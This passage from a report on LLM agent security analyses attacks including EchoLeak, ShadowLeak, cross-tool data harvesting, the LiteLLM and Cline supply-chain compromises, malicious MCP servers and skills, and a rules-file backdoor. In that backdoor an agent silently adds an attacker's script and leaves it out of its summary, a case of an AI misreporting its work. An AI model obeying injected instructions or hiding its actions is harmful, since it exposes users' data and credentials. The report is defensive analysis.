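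Tools in these frameworks generally can't read each other's results, but the agent keeps those results in its record of the task, and the model uses that record to write the input for the next tool. An attacker can therefore describe a malicious tool as a helper for a popular one and list the data they want as an input. In one demonstration, a tool described as checking locations for an airport search also requested the user's current address, and the agent supplied the address if it had it. The malicious tool may also do its advertised job, so the user sees nothing unusual.

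Li and colleagues built an automated tester called Chord to find out how many tools an attacker could target in this way. They collected 281 tools and tested the 66 they could run without paid accounts or complicated set-up. For each tool, Chord generated two malicious companions, one designed to run just before it and one just after. It then gave an agent five suitable tasks for each companion. If the agent used the companion in fewer than three of them, Chord could rewrite the companion's description and try again. Further tests checked whether the companion could collect data or corrupt the other tool's input or results.

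Chord inserted a malicious companion for 50 of the 66 tools (76%). It harvested data from 48 tools (73%) and corrupted information from 45 (68%). The study's introduction describes the last two percentages as shares of the 50 tools, but they are shares of all 66.

A tool needed only one success in five attempts to count as vulnerable in these figures, but the typical success rate was often much higher. For LangChain tools, the median rate of successful harvesting was 100% when the companion ran first and 30% when it ran second. For LlamaIndex tools, the medians were 80% and 60%.

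The word "vulnerable" is also slightly misleading, because the targeted tool may have no fault. The weakness is in how the agent chooses tools and fills in their inputs. The tests also begin with the malicious tool already available to the agent, so they don't measure how often attackers get that far. Li and colleagues argue that this starting point is realistic because developers often import tools in bundles and tools in many public collections get little vetting.

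Existing defences made little difference. Li and colleagues tried four defences on ten of the tools, including one that removes unnecessary data from tool inputs. When the companion ran first, harvesting succeeded in 49% of attempts without a defence and in 50% to 59% with one. The input filter failed because the requested data looked relevant, as a home address does for a tool that checks locations. This is a serious problem for data minimisation in agents, because a filter may have to rely on a tool's own description to judge what the tool needs. An earlier version of the study, Li, Liao and Cui's *Les Dissonances* (2025), recommends that frameworks restrict what data an agent may pass to each tool. Labels that follow the data could help to enforce these restrictions.

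Li and colleagues also tried the LangChain companions on two newer models from 2025. When the companion was meant to run before the other tool, GPT-4o had used it in 75% of attempts, compared with 58% for GPT-OSS 120B and 26% for Llama 4 Scout. They suggest that better reasoning makes a model more susceptible because it understands how the two tools relate. Llama 4 Scout often made invalid tool calls, which fits this explanation. But GPT-4o had generated the companions, so they may simply have suited it best.

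### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain internal data by sending an employee an email, and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June, according to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak* (2025).

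The email contained hidden instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer then included a web address containing confidential data. The application displaying the answer automatically contacted that address through a Microsoft service it trusted, which sent the data to the attacker. Security researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a link, although the employee still had to use Copilot in a way that brought up the email.

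In MAESTRO's layers, the email entered from the outside ecosystem (layer 7) and joined the internal documents in the data layer (layer 2). The model (layer 1) combined them, and the display application sent the result back outside. The finder's account, Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), introduces the term "LLM Scope Violation" for this technique, which Reddy and Gujral explain as tricking the model into crossing its trust boundary and revealing internal data.

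*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the official vulnerability record as published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that an unauthorised data transfer was possible in a widely used product, but it caused no known harm.

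Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a case, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. In that attack, a phishing email made Copilot collect data from the user's inbox and place it in a link. The user had to click the link, a step EchoLeak did not require. The programmer Simon Willison saw EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already found in about a dozen products. Willison (2025) attributes these attacks to systems combining access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

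Removing any one of these would block this kind of leak, but a useful assistant often needs all three. The same combination appeared in ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. The attack worked every time in controlled tests. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the request came from the agent's own servers rather than the user's computer, so a company that monitored only its own machines could have missed it.

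### The Mixpanel breach

An operator can also lose data that it has deliberately given to an outside service. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage access to its models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). Mixpanel said the attack began with a fraudulent text message (Jungco, *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, 2025).

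The exported data may have included customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI says the attacker did not obtain chats, requests to its models, passwords, access keys or payment details. It first described those affected as API users, then clarified on 19 December that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing. It said it had found no evidence of effects outside Mixpanel's systems.

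This breach is relevant to agents because many operators send data to monitoring vendors much as OpenAI sent data to Mixpanel, although no agent caused the breach and the data came from a website rather than an agent's traces. OpenAI intentionally shared the data, and the clear violation came when the attacker exported it. Checking whether Mixpanel was authorised to receive the data would therefore not have revealed a problem.

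A better test, based on data minimisation, is whether the vendor needed everything it received. Mixpanel helped OpenAI understand product usage. Pseudonymous identifiers might have been enough for much of that work, and the stolen dataset would have been less useful for phishing without names and email addresses. The expense-claims agent's vendor could hold far more sensitive material, since a full trace may contain receipts, bank details and the text of employees' emails.

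## Compromised frameworks and build dependencies

In the Mixpanel breach, an attacker obtained data that OpenAI had passed to a supplier. A supply-chain compromise can also bring an attack into the agent stack through a supplier's software. This can happen even when the operator has configured everything correctly, because the fault may lie with a company or volunteer project the operator has never heard of.

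A component may be malicious or merely vulnerable. A malicious component contains code that someone added to do harm. That code can do damage as soon as it runs, so anyone who has run it should assume the attacker has their credentials and replace them all. A vulnerable component contains an unintentional flaw, which an attacker still has to find a way to exploit. Its operator needs to install the corrected version and check whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway library, had both problems in 2026, when attackers put malicious code into three of its releases and its developers fixed several ordinary flaws in others.

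### How outside code reaches an agent

A dependency is a package that a program needs to run. Developers choose their direct dependencies, which bring in indirect ones. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the CrewAI framework is one of several AI tools that depend on LiteLLM, so someone who builds an agent with CrewAI may install LiteLLM without knowing it.

Many Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. If a developer requests a package without naming a version, the installer usually fetches the newest one. Version pinning means naming an exact version. A lock file pins indirect dependencies too, and records a hash of each package, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends lock files for all applications, since an unpinned program may receive new code every time someone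 installs it.

Pinning also holds back security fixes until someone updates the pin. PyPI suggests combining pinning with a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores releases less than about three days old, except urgent fixes.

Most large projects publish releases through a build pipeline, which automatically tests the code, packages it and uploads it to a registry. The pipeline often runs other people's software, such as testing tools and security scanners. It may also hold a publishing token, which the registry accepts as proof that an upload comes from the project. Anyone who steals the token can publish under the project's name.

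An installed library usually has far more access than it needs. Its code runs in the same process as the program that imports it, and the operating system generally grants permissions to the whole process. In the expense-claims agent, the gateway library needs only the key for the language model, but it can also read the credentials for the email and payment systems. The agent framework can read those credentials too.

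A company could instead run the gateway as a separate server that holds only model keys. That would protect the payment credentials, but a gateway shared by many agents collects many keys in one place. Trend Micro concludes that the attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March weren't specifically after AI infrastructure, but that this concentration of keys made the gateway valuable to them.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

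The March compromise began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late February 2026, an intruder exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build pipeline and stole a privileged access token. SOCRadar identifies the intruder as an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) more cautiously notes that the account's activity resembled an automated security-testing bot and differed from other events that Aqua examined.

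Aqua replaced the credentials on 1 March but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time, so an attacker whose credential still worked may have seen some of the replacements. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the surviving access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, a site that hosts code and runs build pipelines. Developers who had pinned the add-on to one of those labels therefore got malicious code. Pinning it to a hash would have protected them, because a hash can't be redirected to different code.

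The malicious code searched the build machine for secrets and then ran the normal scan, so the job appeared to succeed. LiteLLM's pipeline was among those that used Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, attribute the compromise that followed to three weaknesses in that pipeline. It did not pin Trivy to a specific version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials, which the scanner could read even though it needed access only to the code.

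On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the library. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the code ran even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

The official advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), lists private keys, cloud credentials, database settings and command histories among the data the code collected. The code sent this data to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own and installed a backdoor disguised as a "System Telemetry Service". On Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers, it also tried to start privileged containers on every machine. CloudSEK points out that these functions may not have succeeded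 everywhere the code ran.

Had the expense-claims agent installed version 1.82.8, the attack would have followed this path through MAESTRO's original seven layers:

| Link | What the attackers did or could do | Place in the agent stack |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy's release system | Published a malicious scanner | Outside the stack |
| LiteLLM's build pipeline | Copied the publishing credentials while the scanner ran | Outside the stack |
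| PyPI | Uploaded two malicious releases under LiteLLM's name | Outside the stack |
| The gateway library | Ran their code when Python started | Layer 3 |
| The container | Copied the agent's credentials | Layer 4 |
| Services that accept those credentials | Use the model, read documents or make payments | Layers 1, 2 and 7 |

The operator controls only some of the last three links, and could have stopped the attack at the fourth by pinning LiteLLM.

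The evidence linking the LiteLLM compromise to Trivy is strong but incomplete. PyPI and the official advisory state that the attackers obtained LiteLLM's token through Trivy. However, CloudSEK notes that nobody has published the record of the job that ran the malicious scanner, or evidence tying a specific stolen token to the uploads. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* effectively rules out one alternative, an attack on LiteLLM's own GitHub workflows, but describes the exact route as unconfirmed.

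Some accounts seem to disagree about whether the build pipeline published the malicious versions or the attackers uploaded them directly. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that these are stages of one attack, in which the pipeline exposed the credential and the attackers then used it. This fits LiteLLM's finding that the uploads bypassed its normal release process.

### Discovery, downloads and the users who escaped

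Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the malicious code because it contained a bug. McMahon was testing an MCP server in Cursor, an AI code editor, when the computer almost stopped responding. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that the server had an unpinned dependency, which an installation tool downloaded automatically. LiteLLM was installed as an indirect dependency. The attack did not involve prompt injection.

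The startup file in version 1.82.8 launched a second copy of Python. That copy processed the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes this as an unintended side effect. Without it, the malicious releases might have stayed available for much longer.

Sources disagree about how long the compromised LiteLLM releases were available and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the availability as about 40 minutes, a figure many later reports repeat, but PyPI puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's analysis, which found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports over 119,000 during the whole attack.

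PyPI's two figures are consistent with each other, implying about 780 downloads a minute, a little under half of LiteLLM's usual rate of roughly 1,700 across all versions. If all 119,000 downloads had happened in 40 minutes, the rate would have been almost 3,000 a minute, well above normal. PyPI also carried out the quarantine, so its longer figure is probably the better one, although LiteLLM has not adopted it. For checking old installation records, LiteLLM's wider audit window, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, is safer.

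PyPI roughly estimates from the same numbers that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, assuming average traffic that day. Hnyk's analysis of other packages' declared requirements similarly found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious releases.

Pinning, which means fixing dependencies to specific versions, explains most of the cases in which LiteLLM users avoided the malicious packages. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package for running the gateway as a server, pinned its dependencies and did not use the malicious packages. LiteLLM reports that customers of its cloud service were also unaffected, as were people who installed from the source code on GitHub, which the attackers had not changed. People who already had an older version and did not upgrade that day were unaffected too, whether or not they had a pinning policy.

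### The exposure counts published in August

In August 2026, headlines reported that the attack on LiteLLM had exposed more than 2,500 companies. The figure comes from an investigation CloudSEK published on 11 August. CloudSEK had obtained files that it believed the attackers had captured, and it matched them to organisations using details such as build machine names and developers' email addresses.

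Other companies published similar counts from the stolen material. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that Hudson Rock found 433,909 files in a 153 GB archive and linked them to 2,488 business domains. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) gives totals from CloudSEK's list. These counts largely cover the same campaign, so they shouldn't be added together.

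Most of the exposure predates the malicious LiteLLM releases. Of the 2,188 timestamped organisation records SOCRadar examined, 2,085 (95%) showed activity before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 19 March at 18:05 UTC, 18 minutes after the attackers published the malicious version of Trivy. The other 103 organisations first appeared on 24 March, and some of them may also have been compromised through Trivy.

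The data suggests that LiteLLM accounts for few of the organisations in the August headlines. SOCRadar's own headline, that LiteLLM exposed more than 2,500 companies, doesn't fit its analysis. However, the 103 is not a count of LiteLLM's victims, because an organisation exposed through Trivy on 20 March could have installed LiteLLM four days later. The files also come from build pipelines, so they may be of little use for judging exposure on developers' laptops or in production agents.

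An organisation's appearance in the data also doesn't establish that anyone stole a usable credential from it. Volkswagen's entry lists 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets, while another organisation's lists 3,459 secrets from only six files. CloudSEK warns that its "secrets" field does not count unique or confirmed stolen credentials, so Kurmi's title claims more than the data support. CloudSEK's August timeline describes the 434,000 items as potentially exposed pipelines, but the company told The Hacker News that they were captured files and records of data transfers.

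The Hacker News reports that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected the company Mercor. Two other confirmed victims were compromised through the Trivy attack rather than LiteLLM. The security company Checkmarx lost control of some of its code repositories, and the European Union's cyber security service concluded with high confidence that the attack led to the theft of about 92 GB of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account.

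### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It replaced long-lived PyPI tokens with Trusted Publishers, a system in which PyPI gives an approved pipeline a short-lived token for each release. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists other safeguards, including signed container images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Even so, on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

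An unrevoked key led to the LiteLLM compromise. According to *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), The Vanguard USA's summary of LiteLLM's final analysis, the team had accidentally put the master key to an experimental agent platform in a public repository in May. Someone noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but the master key stayed active. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform.

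The platform needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. Its developers had given it a token belonging to an owner of the whole organisation, so the attacker gained control of every LiteLLM repository. From there, the attacker stole tokens from two engineers. In the week of the malicious release, LiteLLM had relaxed its laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

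Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that, during the investigation, LiteLLM suspected the tokens had come from the logs of an internal gateway. That explanation still circulates, but LiteLLM has since said that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete, so the later analysis should take precedence.

This time, users of the official container images were also exposed, because the "latest" and "main-stable" tags pointed to the malicious image for about two and a half hours. An operator who had pinned the previous version would have been safe. The PyPI release received about 49,000 downloads in under two hours. Within four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

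Short-lived publishing tokens would have made the March attack much harder, but they gave no protection against someone who controlled the pipeline that received them. The October attack also began with an agent platform that had far more authority than its task required, a problem it shared with an incident at another company earlier in the year.

### An agent inside Cline's build pipeline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025, its developers added an automated workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read each new problem report on GitHub and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, so strangers could send text directly to an agent inside the project's development system.

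The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a prompt injection in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's commands. The agent had no direct access to Cline's publishing tokens, but its workflow shared temporary storage with the more privileged workflow that prepared releases. An attacker could use that storage to pass malicious files to the release workflow, which would then expose its tokens.

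On 17 February 2026, an attacker used a stolen token to publish Cline 2.3.0 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The Hacker News reports that the theft followed the route Khan had described, although the attacker's identity and purpose remained unclear. The only unauthorised addition to the release was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own computers.

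Developers downloaded the release about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs considered the overall impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. The same token would have let the attacker publish a credential stealer like the one in LiteLLM, which could have done much more damage.

The LiteLLM attack in March and the Cline attack both turned a minor part of a build pipeline into a way to publish software. The LiteLLM attacker needed to replace the scanner's code, while the Cline attacker could leave the agent's code unchanged and put instructions in text it read. Pinning every dependency would not have prevented this injection, but narrower permissions for the agent and separate storage for the release workflow would have limited its effects.

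### Vulnerable frameworks

An ordinary flaw in a framework can also expose an agent's credentials. In December 2025, LangChain's developers fixed CVE-2025-68664, a serialization flaw in langchain-core, the library that underlies the LangChain framework. Serialization converts an object in a program's memory into data that the program can store or send, and deserialization rebuilds the object from that data.

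LangChain marks its own serialized objects with a reserved key, but its serialization functions failed to escape this key when it appeared in ordinary data. If an attacker supplied data with the same structure, LangChain could later rebuild it as one of its own objects.

This mattered because one type of object stands for a secret. When LangChain rebuilt such an object, it could fill in the value from the program's environment variables, where many agents keep their credentials. Creating other objects could trigger actions, such as a request to an outside server.

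Prompt injection was a possible way in, because an attacker might influence extra fields in a model's response. In the expense-claims agent, an email from outside (layer 7) could affect the model's response (layer 1). When the framework stored and reloaded that response (layer 3), it could expose credentials from the container (layer 4). The attack required the application to serialize untrusted data and load it again, but some of LangChain's own streaming and logging features did this. The corrected versions escape the reserved key, restrict which objects LangChain will rebuild, and no longer read secrets from the environment by default.

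Some flaws leak credentials without any attacker. In March 2026, shortly before its supply-chain compromise, LiteLLM reported a bug in how it logged the results of guardrails, which are filters that check requests to a model. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could log it along with the user's access key in readable form. Administrators could then read the key in spending records and monitoring traces, as could anyone else with access to the monitoring system. In MAESTRO's terms, a fault in layer 3 caused a leak in layer 5.

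### Is command execution in MCP a vulnerability?

It is sometimes unclear whether a component is vulnerable. In April 2026, OX Security reported what it considered a fundamental flaw in Anthropic's software for MCP. When an MCP server runs on the same machine as the agent, the application normally starts it by executing a command from its configuration. OX found that Anthropic's software would execute any command it received, even one that did not start a working MCP server.

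This becomes dangerous when an application lets outsiders edit the configuration. OX first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that let users supply the command for a custom server. The command ran on the computer that hosted the agent, so a user could take control of that computer. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX ran commands on six live services belonging to companies. OX's work led to ten entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical.

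OX argues that Anthropic should fix the shared software rather than expect tens of thousands of developers to each find and correct the same problem. OX estimates that the flaw could put as many as 200,000 servers at risk, but it did not show that an outsider could control the commands on all of them.

Anthropic and LangChain both told OX that this was expected behaviour. Anthropic said it did not consider it a valid vulnerability because the attack requires a file change that the user can approve or reject. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with this way of connecting to servers, and said developers are responsible for securing their own code.

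Anthropic's answer makes sense for a person who sets up an MCP server on their own computer. They can already run any command they like, and software designed to start other programs has to run commands. The answer is much weaker for a hosted service, where a stranger may enter the command and the company that owns the machine is never asked to approve it.

LiteLLM had the hosted version of the problem, recorded as CVE-2026-30623. Its gateway let users add MCP servers, so anyone with a valid LiteLLM key could reach the feature that ran the command. LiteLLM fixed this without waiting for a change from Anthropic, and now requires an administrator's role. This supports Anthropic's view that applications can prevent the attack. But the number of products in which OX found the same mistake suggests that many developers did not realise they had to prevent it themselves. A safer default in the shared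 software would have protected them.

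## Compromised tools, skills and connectors

A developer adds a library like LiteLLM to an agent before the agent starts work, but the agent can also add components while it is running. It may connect to a new MCP server, load a skill or fetch a set of prompts from a website. These components form the agent's run-time supply chain, and an attacker who controls any of them can influence what the agent does next.

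### How run-time components differ from build dependencies

An agent may choose its own components at run time, whereas a person or a lock file has normally fixed a program's build dependencies in advance. *SoK* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026), a review of attacks on running agents, gives the invented example of an agent that books business travel. Asked to arrange a trip to Berlin, the agent searches the web for hotels and finds a blog that promises a corporate discount. The blog recommends a Python library for claiming the discount, and the agent downloads and runs it, although nobody who approved the agent had heard of the blog or the library.

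An agent chooses tools largely by comparing the user's request with the descriptions of the available tools, whereas a build tool looks up a package by its exact name. An attacker can therefore write a description that matches common requests so well that the agent chooses the malicious tool over the genuine one. The attacker can also use the description to give the model instructions that it obeys, or to request data that belongs to another tool, as in cross-tool harvesting.

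Run-time components can also change after someone has approved them. Pinning a component's version helps if it is a package on the operator's own machine, but not if it is a remote MCP server, because the server's owner can replace the code without the operator downloading anything. Many run-time components are missing from dependency files, so a security team that checks only those files won't find them.

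Yang and colleagues divide the use of a tool into three phases. In discovery, the agent turns a request into the name of a tool. In implementation, it fetches and loads the tool's code. In invocation, it runs the tool, which they write as:

Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

T is the tool, θ is the input the agent gives it, and C is the context in which it runs, including any credentials. The tool returns an output, o, and has side effects, Δ, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Agents are poor at noticing a malicious tool because they read o and usually have no independent view of Δ. If an email tool sends an extra copy to a stranger and then returns "sent", the output is what the agent expected.

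Yang and colleagues overstate the contrast with ordinary software. They describe traditional dependencies as a finite list, fixed before deployment and supplied by verified vendors. But many LiteLLM installations were unpinned, and many packages come from unverified volunteers. An agent can also have a fixed supply chain, if its operator limits it to a short list of pinned tools. The difference is greatest for agents that are allowed to install things themselves, as coding agents often are.

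### OWASP's definition

OWASP (2025) published a ranked list of ten agent risks on 9 December, which covers these attacks under ASI04, "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". According to the definition quoted in disesdi's AI security newsletter, these vulnerabilities arise when third parties provide agents, tools and related artefacts that "may be malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit".

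Read literally, this covers almost every agent, since nearly all include parts their operator didn't make. disesdi makes the same point. It would also cover the LiteLLM compromise, an attack on an ordinary library. But OWASP emphasizes what happens at run time. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, describes ASI04 in terms of how easily attackers can poison run-time components.

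In a later talk, *Agentic Security*, one of the list's leaders names more specific kinds of component (Sotiropoulos, 2026): third-party tools, prompt packs, extensions, MCP servers, outside agents and the "cards" those agents use to describe themselves. Agents load these dynamically and trust them without strong verification. Snyk adds registries and update channels, because an attacker who controls one of them can reach many agents at once.

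### An update that copied every email

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let agents send email through Postmark, and it worked because the developer had copied the code from Postmark's genuine project on GitHub. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address. The security company Koi noticed the change and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

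The server ran on the user's machine, between the agent and Postmark. The agent wrote an ordinary email and passed it to the server, which then added the hidden recipient, so neither the model nor a person who approved the email would have seen anything wrong. This exposed whatever the emails contained. Koi mentions password resets, invoices and internal memos.

The Postmark-MCP package may have been clean for only about two days. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded it on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September. Koi says users came to trust the tool over 15 clean versions, but Postmark's name probably attracted more users than the track record did. According to The Stack, Postmark said that it had not yet put its own MCP server on npm, so a developer who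 looked for one there could not have found the real one.

The package had 1,643 downloads in total, and some of those must have been of the clean versions. To estimate the damage, Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, each at a separate organisation. That gives 300 organisations and, at 10 to 50 emails a day each, 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi presents these figures as guesses, and they are probably too high for a package only days old, because download counts include automated systems that copy or scan new packages.

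When Koi contacted the developer, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying. That stopped new installations, but the malicious version would still have copied existing users' emails until they removed it.

### Skills that changed after people installed them

The attackers whom Zenity Labs described in August 2026 used a similar delay with skills. They cloned existing skills and published the copies under similar names on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had collected a good number of installs, the attackers added instructions to steal credentials.

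TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* lists what the altered skills told agents to collect, including developers' server login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for publishing packages. The skills also told agents to bundle these with details of the machine and send them to the attackers. A skill is part of the agent's instructions, but the harm extends to the machine where the agent runs and to every service that accepts a stolen credential.

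The agent already had permission to read those files, so the attackers did not have to break into anything. The agent did much of the stealing itself by following written instructions, unlike in postmark-mcp, where a line of code did it. The skill contained nothing malicious in its first weeks, so a reviewer who approved it then could not have caught the attack. Skills that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination.

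One family of the cloned skills had more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's headline puts this number next to a claim about victims, but the number counts installs, not people, and one developer or automated system can install a skill many times. Zenity could not say how many people had lost credentials.

The researchers also found dozens of other skills that behaved maliciously or dangerously. About 30% of the dangerous skills abused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or OpenClaw to install malware on the user's machine. Hundreds more names were registered but empty, and Zenity believes someone was holding them for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but as with postmark-mcp, users still have to delete their own copies.

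### A false Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace

An attacker doesn't have to wait for a component to earn trust if it borrows a name that people already trust. In *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, Arghire (2026) reported on 2 November that an attacker had published a malicious extension disguised as Claude Code in the extension marketplace for the code editor Cursor.

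The extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that starts on the victim's machine and lets the attacker reach it remotely. Firewalls mostly screen connections from outside, so one that starts inside is more likely to get through.

An editor extension is ordinary software that runs as soon as the editor loads it, without a model having to read or follow any instructions. This makes the case more like a traditional fake app than like the cloned skills. It is included here because it targets developers who use coding agents. They expect an agent to read files, run commands and contact outside servers, so a fake one can do all three without looking out of place. Their machines may also hold credentials for the systems they work on.

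It is unclear how many people installed the extension or whether the tunnel ever worked, so the case is weak evidence of how much harm impostor extensions do, though it is good evidence that a marketplace let one through.

### Instruction files that coding agents follow

Many software projects now contain a file of instructions for coding agents, such as which libraries to use, how to name things and which tests to run. The agent reads the file at the start of each session, usually without being asked. Developers often copy these files between projects.

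Anyone who can change an agent's rules file can direct the agent. Pillar Security demonstrated this with Cursor and GitHub Copilot in March 2025, using a technique it called the "Rules File Backdoor". Its researchers hid instructions in a rules file using invisible characters. When they asked the agent for a simple web page, it included a script from a site the researchers controlled and did not mention the script in its summary.

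The instruction file is stored in the project with the code, so anyone who copies the project also copies the file. If the developer accepts the page and publishes it, visitors to the site run the script, even if they have never used the coding agent.

Pillar's case was a demonstration, so it had no victims. GitHub and Cursor both replied that users are responsible for checking what the agent writes. That is how the products are meant to work, but checking is hard for a developer who can't see the instructions that shaped the code. Their reply is also less convincing as agents write more code and people read less of it line by line.

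A stranger can plant such a file by publishing a useful-looking template, proposing a change to an open-source project, or including the file in a package or skill. In the last case, the file arrives through an ordinary supply chain and then takes effect through the model.

### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let these companies connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. For each connection, Drift held a token that allowed it to read the company's Salesforce data.

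Google's Mandiant unit, which Salesloft hired to investigate, found that attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole those tokens. Google's threat intelligence group found that the attackers used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They then searched the exported records for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords that people had pasted into support requests.

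Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Several were security companies. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text of its support cases. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

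The attackers obtained the access that each customer had already given to Drift. Because their requests carried valid tokens, they looked to Salesforce like the connector's normal activity. The attackers did not trick a model or alter any copy of the software that customers had, and no customer installed a bad update.

The five cases fall in different places in MAESTRO's original seven layers, and they differ in how far pinning would have protected the operator.

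| Case | Where the component sits | Where the harm falls | Would pinning have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | An outside tool (layer 7) | The contents of emails, which may come from layer 2 | Yes, at version 1.0.15 or earlier |
| Cloned skills | The agent's instructions and scripts (layer 3) | Credentials on the machine (layer 4) | Yes, at a version from before the change |
| False Claude Code extension | The coding tool (layer 3) | The developer's machine (layer 4) | No, since the product was false from the start |
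| Planted instruction file | The agent's instructions (layer 3) | The software the agent writes, and its users | Only if someone had checked the pinned file |
| Salesloft Drift | A connected service (layer 7) | Records in another connected service (layer 7) | No, since the customers' software did not change |

If an analyst places both Drift and Salesforce in layer 7, the Drift theft stays within that layer and does not count as a cross-layer threat by this method. Yet it crossed trust boundaries between three companies and exposed more organisations than any of the other four is known to have exposed.

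### Deprecated servers that agents install from memory

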